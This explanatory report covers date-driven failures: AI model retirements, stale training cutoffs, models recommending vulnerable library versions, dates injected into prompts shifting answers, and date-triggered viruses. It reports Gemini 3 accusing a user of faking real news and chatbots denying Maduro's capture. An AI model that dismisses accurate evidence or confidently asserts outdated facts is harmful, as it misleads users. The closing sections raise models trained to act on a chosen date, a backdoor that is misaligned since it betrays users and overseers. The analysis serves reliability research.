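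The 47-day limit covers public website certificates, but Mozilla, Google and Ericsson used certificates made for their own products. The limit would not have prevented the failures at Mozilla or Google, and almost certainly not the one at Ericsson. Manufacturers can still put a ten-year certificate in a device and lose track of when it expires.

### Retirement dates for AI models

Most companies that build on a large AI model do not run it themselves. Their applications send requests over the internet to a provider, and each request includes the model's name. Providers regularly shut off old models to make room for new ones, and requests from every application that still uses the old name then start failing on the same day.

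*Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list for its Claude models, divides a model's life into four stages. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*.

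Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were retired on 15 June 2026. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from Make, a service for linking programs into automatic workflows, warned customers that any workflow using either model would return an error after that date. The notice does not give the number of customers still using them. Workflows that ran only occasionally would have failed later, at their next run, like monthly payroll programs with year 2000 faults.

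The provider's servers enforce a model's retirement date, so a customer cannot avoid it by setting a clock back, as Chromecast owners did when a certificate expired. However, the provider can postpone a retirement if too many customers are unprepared, while nobody can change the date in a certificate already in use. Anthropic's dates apply only to the platforms it operates. If a company tests its application through one cloud service and serves customers through another, the application may therefore pass every test and still fail when the second service retires the model.

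When requests to a retired AI model fail with an explicit error, the cause is easy to find. The cloud company DigitalOcean emails customers 14 days before retiring a model and again at 7 days, when it removes the model from its control panel. On the retirement date, requests return "404 Model not found". An engineer who sees this error can restore service in minutes by entering the name of a newer model, though checking that the new model does the job properly takes longer.

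A provider can also send requests for the old model to a newer one. Databricks' *Retired models policy* allows this for a short time when a supplier gives too little notice, provided the replacement costs the same and is backwards compatible. After the full notice period, requests fail. The redirection prevents an immediate outage, but all applications change models together and may show no error. Suppose an insurer's program uses a model to label each claim "urgent" or "routine", and the new model labels slightly fewer claims urgent. Every request still gets a valid answer, so the insurer may not find out until customers complain.

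Renewing a certificate is simpler than replacing an AI model, because the new certificate does exactly the same job as the old one. A new model may be better on average but worse at one customer's task, so each customer has to test it before switching. Customers who put this off until the last week will all be testing at the same time.

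## AI models whose knowledge stops at the same date

An AI model's training cutoff causes failures when something in the world later changes and the model keeps giving the old answer. Unlike a retirement date, it causes none on the day it falls, because the developer usually hasn't released the model yet.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A developer trains a model on text, much of it from the web, collected up to some date. Further training can add newer facts but can also damage what the model learned before. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, give this as one reason developers rarely update a model after release. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the model's knowledge was already about ten months out of date when Google released it in November 2025.

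A stated cutoff can mean either the date a model's training data ends or what Anthropic calls the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists both as June 2026 for that model. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data.

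Such gaps are expected because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last few months before a cutoff are thinly covered. *Dated Data* (2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a particular source as the date when its knowledge of that source actually stops. It found that this date often differs drastically from the cutoff the developer reports, and traced the difference to two causes. First, a copy of the web made in 2023 contains much text from earlier years. Second, slightly different old versions of a page can survive developers' attempts to remove duplicates and outnumber the current version. A model with a reported cutoff of 2023 might therefore give tax advice based on the 2022 rules.

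Pęzik and colleagues measured models' knowledge cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the dates when a model's scores suddenly fell.

| Model | Cutoff the developer states | Dates at which scores fell |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
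| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Asking a model is a poor way to find its knowledge cutoff. Grok-4's stated cutoff was November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021, two years before its scores fell.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops had an initial round of training that ended at the first drop, and were then trained on a smaller amount of newer text. That may be right, but in their ranking, five models from four companies have a first drop in the same eight days of February 2023. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same week. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text that all four companies used, would explain the coincidence at least as well. The later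 drops are steeper and easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 0.93 to 0.05 in December 2024, and the model declined to answer 95% of the questions after that.

### When a stored fact becomes false

On 15 October 2026, governments voted to end leap seconds in May 2027. The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff could include the previous deadline of 2035 and proposals to bring it forward, but not the vote. Giving 2035 as the deadline was correct in September but wrong on 16 October for every instance of the model.

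The vote was the trigger in this case, not the cutoff. A model's knowledge goes out of date gradually, but each fact in it usually becomes false on a single day. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 facts about who holds which office, and each has a 15% chance of changing in a year. About 150 will be false after one year and 278 after two, which averages less than one change a day. A user who depends on one of those facts will still see a sudden failure.

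### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

Telling a model today's date could help it work out that its facts are old, but may not change everything it writes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) showed that a date in the prompt can change what a model says about the year without changing the year implied by its word choice.

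They measured two things. The implied year comes from verb tense. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of the possible next words. A model trained on ordinary text strongly favours "was" or "were" for 1960, and "is", "are" or "will" for a year well in the future. The implied year is the first one for which the past tense becomes less likely than the present and future together:

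$$\text{implied year} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

The stated year is the year a model gives when prompted for it. The researchers averaged its answers to ten such prompts, including a request for a story about the current year, and rounded the result to a whole year.

They tested the implied year on 13 base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions:

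| Base models | End of training data | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, Pythia 1.4B, GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 |
| Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 |

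The average error is 0.85 years, against 2.71 years for the method from *Dated Data*. Eight of the 13 estimates are too early and one is too late, which fits the idea that older text outweighs newer text. A version of the test that also named a month had a slightly smaller average error, but its estimate for OLMo2-7B was January 2029, five years too late.

The implied year and the stated year come from different stages of training. When the developers of OLMo2-1B moved from a large general collection of web text to a smaller, better one, the model's implied year rose from 2021 to 2023. Simple counts of years and tenses in the two collections shifted in the same direction. At this point, the stated year averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years between prompts. It settled on 2023 only after the developers trained the model on example conversations. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted every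 year in those conversations by a fixed amount and repeated this last stage, the stated year shifted by almost exactly the same amount.

The prompting experiment used a version of OLMo2-1B that the researchers had trained with system prompts giving the year. They tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year, 351 in all. The model's stated year matched the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but its implied year matched in only six cases (1.7%). The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

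Other models gave mixed results:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Editing the weights of OLMo2-1B directly could move either year, but an edit aimed at one left the other almost unchanged.

These results do not mean that a model told the date answers 98% of questions wrongly. The experiment measured the next word after a short fragment, used a model far smaller than those behind the main chatbots, and counted a miss by one year as a failure. Users ask whole questions, which give a model much more context. The effect on answers is probably narrower. A model might correctly state that the year is 2026 and then write that something planned for 2025 "will" take place, or describe the latest product it learned about as the newest on sale. Van Adrichem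 and colleagues did not test how often that happens.

A date in the prompt does not give a model any information about events after its cutoff. At best, it lets the model infer that its information may be out of date and that it should search. To do that well, the model needs a reasonably accurate estimate of its own cutoff, but the cutoffs that Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B reported for themselves were wrong by a year or more.

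### Denials of the date and of recent events

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Gemini 3 during early testing that the year was 2025, and the model disputed it. According to his posts, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles and pictures. It accused him of producing them with AI and pointed to details that it claimed showed genuine Wikipedia entries were fake.

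According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the model's web search tool, and once he did, the model checked the headlines he had shown it and accepted the date. Its earlier suspicion was somewhat reasonable, because without search it could not check what he pasted in, and a model that accepted every article a user supplied would be easy to mislead. But this also means that users cannot always correct an out-of-date model by giving it the right facts.

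The next well-known failure occurred even though search was available. American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT replied that it had not happened, and Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that the user had come across misinformation. *Wired* called this expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT the magazine tested.

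CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes that explanation. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The researchers concluded that the service had failed to start a search the first time, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching costs money and slows the answer, so these services decide for each question whether to search. Perplexity's spokesman told *Wired* that its system had marked the question as likely fraud, which led it to spend less computing power on the answer.

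The Tow Center's explanation is more convincing than *Wired*'s, although it rests on very few attempts. Asking a single question on two days cannot show how often the service skips a search, or whether OpenAI changed something in between. On the same day as the Tow Center's test, a reporter for Republic World (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about the capture, and most gave accurate information. The stored facts in every instance were out of date from the moment of the raid, but the answers users received varied with the service, the wording and the day.

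A model may be less likely to run a search when a question doesn't look like news. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model based its answer on older, less protective American limits and did not mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. Anyone who asked about Maduro that weekend had probably seen the news and could spot a mistake, but a safety officer asking about lead might not spot one.

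Software that companies build on a model may not include search. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's own apps give Claude up-to-date information at the start of each conversation, but that these updates do not apply to the API. Developers who use the API have to supply current facts themselves.

### Library versions with known security flaws

Programmers usually build on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other people maintain and release in numbered versions. When somebody finds a security flaw in a library, its maintainers normally publish a corrected version, and public databases list the affected versions. A coding model that learned an old version number can keep recommending that version.

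In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 real Python programming tasks and asked them to note the version of each library they used. Depending on the model, the answers to between 36.7% and 55.7% of the tasks included at least one version with a known flaw, and most of those versions had flaws rated high or critical.

Those percentages are probably higher than an ordinary programmer would see. The researchers chose only tasks that used libraries with at least one recorded flaw. When a model left out the version number, they also assumed the newest release as of February 2026 and counted any flaw in that release. This assumption affected GPT-5.4 least, because it named a version 95% of the time, and its figure was still 46.2%.

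Different models also recommended the same versions. For requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version numbers the models gave were 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. If a serious flaw were found in such a version, programs written with the help of several companies' models would share it.

Most of the unsafe recommendations, however, involved flaws that were already public before the model's cutoff, so they were unsafe from the day the model was released. These flaws made up 81.8% of the total, counting each combination of a flaw and a model once. The median version that GPT-5.4 recommended was about 16 months older than its cutoff, and across all ten models the gap ranged from 9 to 31 months. Newer training data alone may not help much, because a version that has been in use for years appears in far more tutorials and old projects than its replacement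 does. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff of the ten, January 2026, and the longest gap.

For six of the models, including those with the shortest and longest gaps, Wang and colleagues got the cutoff by asking the model. Kimi-K2.5's answer, for example, was April 2024, but it named 95 versions released after that. Wang and colleagues think models guessed the next number in a series. But the model's training data may also have run later than its answer, in which case the gap is longer than nine months and even more of the flaws were public in time. The 81.8% is therefore approximate, and a stated cutoff that is too early would make it too low.

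The remaining flaws are made public after the cutoff, so a recommendation becomes known to be unsafe on a definite day. Suppose programmers have started 1,000 projects over the past year with a library version that a model suggested, and a researcher then publishes a flaw in it. The flaw was there all along, but attackers can now look for all 1,000 projects at once, regardless of when they were written. Meanwhile, the model keeps suggesting the same version, which adds about three more projects a day. Software that checks a project's libraries against the flaw databases can warn the owners of existing projects, but new projects need a model with access to current information.

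Old version numbers also cause failures unrelated to security, and these are spread out over time. Python 3.12, released in October 2023, dropped a component that many older libraries needed for installation. On one set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs passed the researchers' installation and compatibility checks under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under 3.12. Each programmer runs into this when they move to the newer Python, and they usually notice because the installation stops with an error.

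Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws had little effect. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction, the share of GPT-5.4's tasks with a flawed version fell from 46.2% to 44.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Giving the models a list of the safest available versions worked much better. It cut GPT-5.4's share to 10.9%, and none of the ten models was above 28%.

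### How far the year 2000 comparison holds

Programmers in the 1960s wrote software that assumed the century was the twentieth, and a model's weights similarly reflect the world as its training text described it. Both assumptions are harmless until the world changes, but each is present in a very large number of copies, so switching to a spare copy doesn't help. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the end of the training data for all four models in its range, so a customer who switches from one to another for a second opinion on the October vote about leap seconds gets an answer based on training data with the same end date.

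The first big difference from the Year 2000 problem is that a model's knowledge does not all go out of date on one known day. Everyone knew when 2000 would begin, and a programmer could find the faulty date subtraction by reading the code. A model has thousands of facts that will go out of date on different days, most of them unknown in advance, and nobody can find those days by inspecting the model's weights. Some changes, such as a new tax rate, are scheduled, but others, such as the capture of a president or the discovery of a security flaw, are not.

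Outdated facts in a model also cause errors much less evenly than two-digit years did. A payroll program with a two-digit year processed every employee's record, whereas an outdated fact causes an error only when a question depends on it. If one question in 10,000 concerns Venezuela's president, a service that answers a million questions a day will give about 100 wrong answers a day, or about ten if it searches the web for nine in ten of those questions. These numbers rise when the news breaks, because an event that makes a fact false also leads many more people to ask about it, most of them in the first few hours.

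The most important practical difference from the year 2000 problem is search. A model can look up a current fact and give the right answer with its weights unchanged, whereas a company could not fix its year 2000 faults by letting each program look up the century. Services that search reliably are therefore unlikely to fail simultaneously on the scale people feared in 1999. However, they depend on one more shared component. If a provider's search tool stopped working, every instance that relied on it would go back to its stored facts at the same moment, and many of the answers would look no different from usual.

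## The current date as a daily change in every model's input

Many AI services put today's date into every prompt so the model can judge whether its facts are too old and it should run a search. The date changes once a day for all instances, and this small change can alter their answers to questions unrelated to dates.

### How the date gets into a prompt

A language model reads its input as one text. A chat template, a short program that comes with the model, assembles that text from the system prompt, the user's message and any earlier conversation. Some templates also add the date. In the tutorial *Yet Another Way to Play with LLM; Chat Template*, a programmer gives the template for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B a short system prompt and the message "Hello!", then prints the result. The template has added the model's knowledge cutoff and the line "Today Date: 25 Aug 2025" above the system prompt.

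That template uses a date from the developer if there is one, and otherwise reads the clock of the computer it runs on. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six open models (models whose weights anyone can download). Five of the six read the clock:

| Open model | Date in the prompt by default |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3, GPT-OSS-20B | Today's date |
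| Granite 3.3, Mistral Small | Today's date, unless the developer writes a system prompt |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 July 2024, unless someone supplies another date |

A provider can also add the date to a model's input. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 gave the correct date when accessed through the provider OpenRouter, although the model's template contains no date. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, using a system prompt that only told it to speak French. The model gave the right date in French, so OpenAI must have supplied it. Anthropic has also put the date in the system prompt of its Claude apps.

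A company that sends the same question just before and just after midnight may therefore be giving the model two different inputs.

### Whose midnight?

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave the date out of their prompts because the model already has it in UTC. The date therefore changes for all of OpenAI's customers at once, at midnight UTC. When a company runs an open model on its own servers, the date changes at midnight in the servers' time zone, which may also be UTC.

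In August 2026, a developer five hours behind UTC described the trouble this can cause in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. At 10:39 p.m. on Thursday 13 August, the developer gave a GPT-5.6 model the correct local date, and the model repeated it. With OpenAI's web search tool attached, the model answered the same request with "Friday, August 14, 2026", although it had not run a search. The tool had apparently added a line with the UTC date, which overrode the developer's date. Setting the tool's time zone to Bogotá did not help. In that time zone, the fault would recur every evening from 7 p.m. to midnight, and the developer had records of the model putting the next day's date into reminders. In Tokyo, it would give users the previous day's date until 9 a.m.

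A new date can also make a provider repeat computation. A provider can save the work of processing the start of a prompt and reuse it for later prompts that begin the same way. A participant in the forum thread *TO OPENAI* pointed out that OpenAI's date line comes near the start of every GPT-5 prompt, so the saved work becomes useless for everyone at midnight UTC. Nobody in the thread measured the effect. It should be brief, because the first request after midnight saves the work again, but it would affect every customer at once, even if no answers changed.

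### Why an irrelevant date can change an answer

A model writes by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next word is, given all the text so far, including the date. Usually one word is much more likely than the others and a different date makes no difference, but sometimes two are almost equally likely. For example, a model might give word A a probability of 41% and word B 40% with Monday's date, and the reverse with Tuesday's. If the software always takes the most likely word (greedy decoding), it picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday. In a long answer, one different word near the beginning can lead to a different line of reasoning.

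In one of Zahran and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.2 3B had to find when x² + 1 equals zero in arithmetic with only two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. With the date 10 February 2025, it calculated that 1² + 1 = 2 and answered that there was no solution because 2 was not zero. With the date 12 February, it correctly treated the result as zero and found x = 1.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the answers that changed with the date were mostly the uncertain ones. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B assigned an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same for every date in 2024, and 42% to answers that changed. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 99% and 77%, so a model can assign a fairly high probability to an answer that a different date would change.

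### A different set of mistakes each day

Zahran and colleagues gave each of their six models 96 questions from each of four standard tests, which covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions in four academic subjects, following instructions, and writing code. They used greedy decoding and changed only the date. Repeating a run with the same date produced identical text, so the date must have caused any difference. They used nine dates between 2024 and 2026, eight of them random, and compared every pair.

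For the median combination of model and test, 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong from one date to another. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. Changing the batch size (the number of requests the hardware processes together, which slightly affects rounding) switched 4.2%. The averages for each model were:

| Model | Two plausible dates | Consecutive days | Same date, different batch size |
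|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

Overall accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points between two dates, because answers that became wrong largely cancelled out answers that became right. On the coding test, SmolLM3 changed between right and wrong on 20.5% of the problems, while its score moved by 3.5 points.

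SmolLM3 and GPT-OSS-20B reason at length before answering. On some tests, more than a quarter of their attempts never reached a final answer, and these unfinished attempts counted as wrong. Some of their switches may therefore come from attempts that finished on one date but not on another.

The one-day figure may be too low for some days. The month had the largest effect on the two Llama models' output, and the year had the largest effect on Mistral Small and GPT-OSS-20B. But Zahran and colleagues did not test consecutive days that spanned the end of a month or year. If the pattern holds, the Llama models would change more answers on the first of a month than on an ordinary day, and the other two would change most on 1 January.

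### Broken clocks and deliberately chosen dates

When a template reads a computer's clock, any error in the clock ends up in the prompt. A computer that has lost track of the date may report 1 January 1970, when Unix time begins, or 1 January 2000. Zahran and colleagues found that these two dates had effects similar to those of random dates, raising or lowering accuracy by at most 6.2 points.

A search program looked for worse cases by seeking dates that changed a model's output as much as possible. It could pick any of about 3.7 million dates between the years 0 and 9999, including impossible ones such as 31 February. Only dates found this way caused large, statistically significant losses, and only in the two Llama models. With the date 17 January 3846, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34% on the multiple-choice questions instead of 71%. Llama 3.2 3B lost 21 points on the instruction test with the date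 28 September 1963.

The models had mostly refused to answer, often objecting to the date. Refusals accounted for 33 of the 36 answers that Llama 3.1 8B newly got wrong when given a date in 3846. The exact day also mattered, since the model did slightly better than normal when the date was 14 July 3846.

The 2038 overflow of 32-bit Unix time can set a clock back to 13 December 1901, whereas no ordinary clock fault produces the year 3846. Zahran and colleagues do not report testing the 1901 date, but they tested 14 July in a range of years. Llama 3.2 3B scored 5 to 21 points lower on the instruction test for years from 1800 to 1990. The milder result for 1 January 1970 suggests that another day in the same period may do much less harm. Few people are likely to be using this model in 2038.

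### Every date in 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models with every date in 2024. They measured the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst dates:

| Test | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval, writing code | 4.8 | 7.3 |
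| GSM8K, school mathematics | 7.8 | 14.4 |

These gaps are between the best and worst of 366 dates, so two ordinary dates differ much less. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the best and worst dates are 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation is about half a point. Two random dates would typically differ by about 0.6 points.

The largest GPQA gap, from GPT-OSS-120B, is also less alarming than it looks. The model scored 32.3% with no date in the prompt, and guessing gives 25%. It normally reasons before it answers, but for multiple-choice tests the researchers read its answer immediately, so it was probably close to guessing on many questions.

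The mathematics gaps may include ordinary random variation. For tests with long answers, the researchers kept each model's usual amount of randomness and fixed the random seed, the starting number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable. Even with a fixed seed, a trivial change to the prompt can produce a quite different answer. The researchers did not test other seeds, so it is unknown how much of the 14-point gap a new seed would have produced on the same date. On the same mathematics test, GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of 12.9 points in this study but 4.2 in Zahran and colleagues' greedy runs, although those covered only 15 dates.

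Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues concluded that the date matters more than batch size or numerical precision (how many digits the hardware keeps). The standard deviation of accuracy, as a percentage of the average, was 0.78% across dates, 0.61% across batch sizes and 0.52% across levels of precision. That ranking comes from one model on one test, and compares 366 dates with eight batch sizes and three levels of precision. Since Zahran and colleagues found no clear difference between a one-day change and a new batch size, the date is probably about as disruptive as these technical settings. Unlike the settings, which an operator can keep fixed, the date changes every night.

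The study tested only one proprietary model, GPT-5.1, from 3 to 9 December 2025. OpenAI supplies the date to the model, so the researchers could not set it and had to run the test on seven real days. Accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points. Two runs on each date always gave the same score, so random variation is an unlikely cause. But any other change OpenAI made that week would have looked like an effect of the date.

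### One model's copies change together

A steady score can hide a change that affects every instance of a model. Suppose two companies' models each answer the same six questions on Monday and Tuesday, using greedy decoding:

| Question | Model A, Monday | Model A, Tuesday | Model B, Monday | Model B, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | **Wrong** | Right | Right |
| 2 | Wrong | **Right** | Right | Right |
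| 3 | Right | Right | Right | **Wrong** |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | **Right** |
| 5 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both models score four out of six on both days. But if 10,000 instances of model A receive question 1 on Tuesday, with the same wording and settings, they all get it wrong after all getting it right on Monday. Model B still answers question 1 correctly and makes its new mistake on question 3.

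Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results suggest that different models' scores do not rise and fall on the same dates. The researchers compared every pair of their nine models on each of the three multiple-choice tests, 108 comparisons in all. On 51% of dates, both models were above their own yearly average or both were below it, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.25, so even the strongest accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Correlations were weak even between models from the same family. A new date therefore differs from an outdated fact or an unsafe library version, which several companies' models can share.

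The 51% figure concerns total accuracy, not individual answers. Even if two models' totals move independently, both models could get the same question wrong on the same day. Neither study reports how often that happens.

Randomness makes the copies of one model less synchronized too. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to a question and gives the right one a probability of 51% on Monday and 49% on Tuesday. With greedy decoding, 10,000 instances go from all correct to all wrong. If each instance instead samples its answer from those probabilities, the number correct falls from about 5,100 to about 4,900. Most chat services use some randomness, and their users word questions differently, so a complete overnight switch is more likely in automated systems that send identical prompts with fixed settings.

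Apart from the week with GPT-5.1, both studies used open models that are smaller and less capable than those behind today's main chatbots. Their test questions also had answers that a program could score. On other kinds of work, a date might shift answers in one consistent direction, so the changes would not cancel out. In an informal test from December 2023, quoted by Willison, Rob Lynch found that GPT-4 Turbo's answers to one coding task were about 5% shorter with a December date than with a May date. One task is not enough to establish a seasonal pattern, but such a change would affect all instances in the same way.

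### Fixing the date in tests

Researchers who test the same models on different days can rank them differently just because the date in the prompt has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that changing the date from 26 to 27 June 2024 moved GPT-OSS-120B from second place on MMLU to first. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards and found that none fixed the date by default. They also read 16 conference papers that used models with date-inserting templates. Thirteen reported the type of graphics processor, but none reported the date in the prompt.

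Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date, saving it with every result and reporting it alongside the random seed and similar settings. The date in a prompt can differ from the day of the test, so the test date can't reliably replace a saved prompt. The saved prompts they inspected for Llama 3.2 3B on the Open LLM Leaderboard contained 26 July 2024, although the test ran on 27 September.

A fixed date makes a result repeatable, but the score still depends on the date chosen. Neither study found a date that suited all models. Zahran and colleagues therefore suggest that model developers also test several plausible dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date from the template where possible. Scores without a date fell within the range of scores with one, so removing it had no noticeable effect on accuracy.

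Neither remedy is fully available to someone testing a model through an API that adds its own date. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes telling four models to act as if the date were 6 February 2026. Three did, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, the date OpenAI had supplied, and noted the conflict.

A deployed assistant cannot use a fixed date, because its users need the real one. If a provider had fixed the date at 1 June 2026, by December its assistant would be scheduling "next Friday" in June and would have little reason to search for later events. Every instance would have the same fault, and the error would grow daily. A developer can leave the date out of a program that only translates product descriptions, but the provider of a general assistant cannot know which conversations will need it. Without a date, the model would have to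 look it up or guess the current year, and its guesses tend to stay near the end of its training data. Most assistants will therefore probably keep receiving the date, and an attacker who trains a model to respond to a particular day can expect that day to appear in its prompt.

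## Hidden behaviour set to start on a date

Long before anyone put dates in AI prompts, attackers were writing software that starts doing damage on a chosen day. In ordinary software the date is usually written in the code, so an analyst with a copy can read it. One such attack was widely predicted to be a disaster but did little damage, and another did far more than many analysts expected.

### Michelangelo, 6 March 1992

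The Michelangelo virus spread between PCs on floppy disks from 1991. If an infected machine started up on 6 March of any year, the virus overwrote parts of its hard disk with random data. The virus contained no mention of the artist. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), who studied infections at IBM, report in *Computer Viruses* that an early analyst noticed Michelangelo was born on that day.

In the weeks before 6 March 1992, forecasts of the damage grew from hundreds of thousands of machines to millions. Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* recalls that newspapers widely repeated a figure of up to five million, which they attributed to John McAfee, who sold antivirus software. By late on 6 March, one expert knew of only about 2,000 reports of damage worldwide, according to USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992). That total was probably too low, since a helpline in Johannesburg recorded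 1,350 in South Africa alone. Even if the true total was 20,000, ten times the reported figure, a forecast of five million was 250 times too high.

Warnings prevented some of the damage. CERT/CC (1992), an American computer security centre, had told all organisations to test for the Michelangelo virus before 6 March, and some shops sold out of antivirus software. White and colleagues at IBM tracked several hundred thousand PCs and saw reports of all kinds of viruses jump in the two weeks before the date. People were worried about Michelangelo, but they found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often. White and colleagues estimated that about as many hard disks would fail that day from ordinary faults as would lose data to Michelangelo. Most of the predicted damage was therefore unlikely even without the warnings. It is much harder to tell how much damage warnings prevented in the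 year 2000 problem, because nobody had counted the faults beforehand.

The attack was also less simultaneous than its single date suggests. The virus checked the date only when a PC started up, so leaving the machine off on 6 March postponed the danger for a year. A bug stopped it from working on many older PCs. Two machines at the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert lost data on 5 March, apparently because their clocks had skipped the leap day and were a day ahead.

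### CIH, 26 April 1999

The CIH virus infected Windows programs and spread widely through pirated software. Its most common version was set to activate on 26 April, the anniversary of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. It overwrote the beginning of the hard disk and, on some computer models, erased part of a chip that the computer needed to start. Some analysts expected limited damage because the virus was no longer new and all the main antivirus products could detect it.

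CBS News' *Chernobyl Virus Infects Asia* reported about 300,000 damaged computers each in Turkey and South Korea. A Korean minister said nearly 4% of the country's computers were damaged, while industry officials thought the share might be as high as 15% and the cost as high as $250 million. These round figures, collected within a day, are rough, but the contrast with the United States is too large to be a counting error. The American response team knew of only 70 cases by midday on the 26th and later confirmed 2,328.

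The CIH virus was set to trigger on the same date everywhere, but some places were better prepared than others. A different virus, Melissa, had disrupted American and European companies a month earlier, and many people who updated their antivirus software in response also removed CIH. In Turkey, an engineer told reporters that nobody had heeded the warnings.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *Chernobyl Plus 7 Years* describes an accountant who came into a bakery's office to finish a report. The first computer she switched on failed, so she started the others, and all ten failed. None could replace the first because they all had the same infection and the same date.

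The day of the week probably mattered too. A rarer version of CIH triggered on the 26th of every month. It did little in the United States on Sunday, 26 July 1998, but affected about 750 computers there on Wednesday, 26 August. The virus had also had another month to spread by then.

### South Korea, 20 March 2013

Dark Reading's *South Korea Attackers Set Time Bomb For Data-Destroying Malware* (2013) reports that attackers planted data-wiping software on computers at a small group of South Korean companies and set it to start at 2 p.m. local time on Wednesday 20 March 2013. South Korean officials said the software wiped as many as 32,000 computers at three banks and three television networks, and disabled cash machines and online banking for a day or more (The Washington Times, 2013). The attackers chose which companies to infect, whereas Michelangelo and CIH spread wherever floppy disks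 or infected programs took them.

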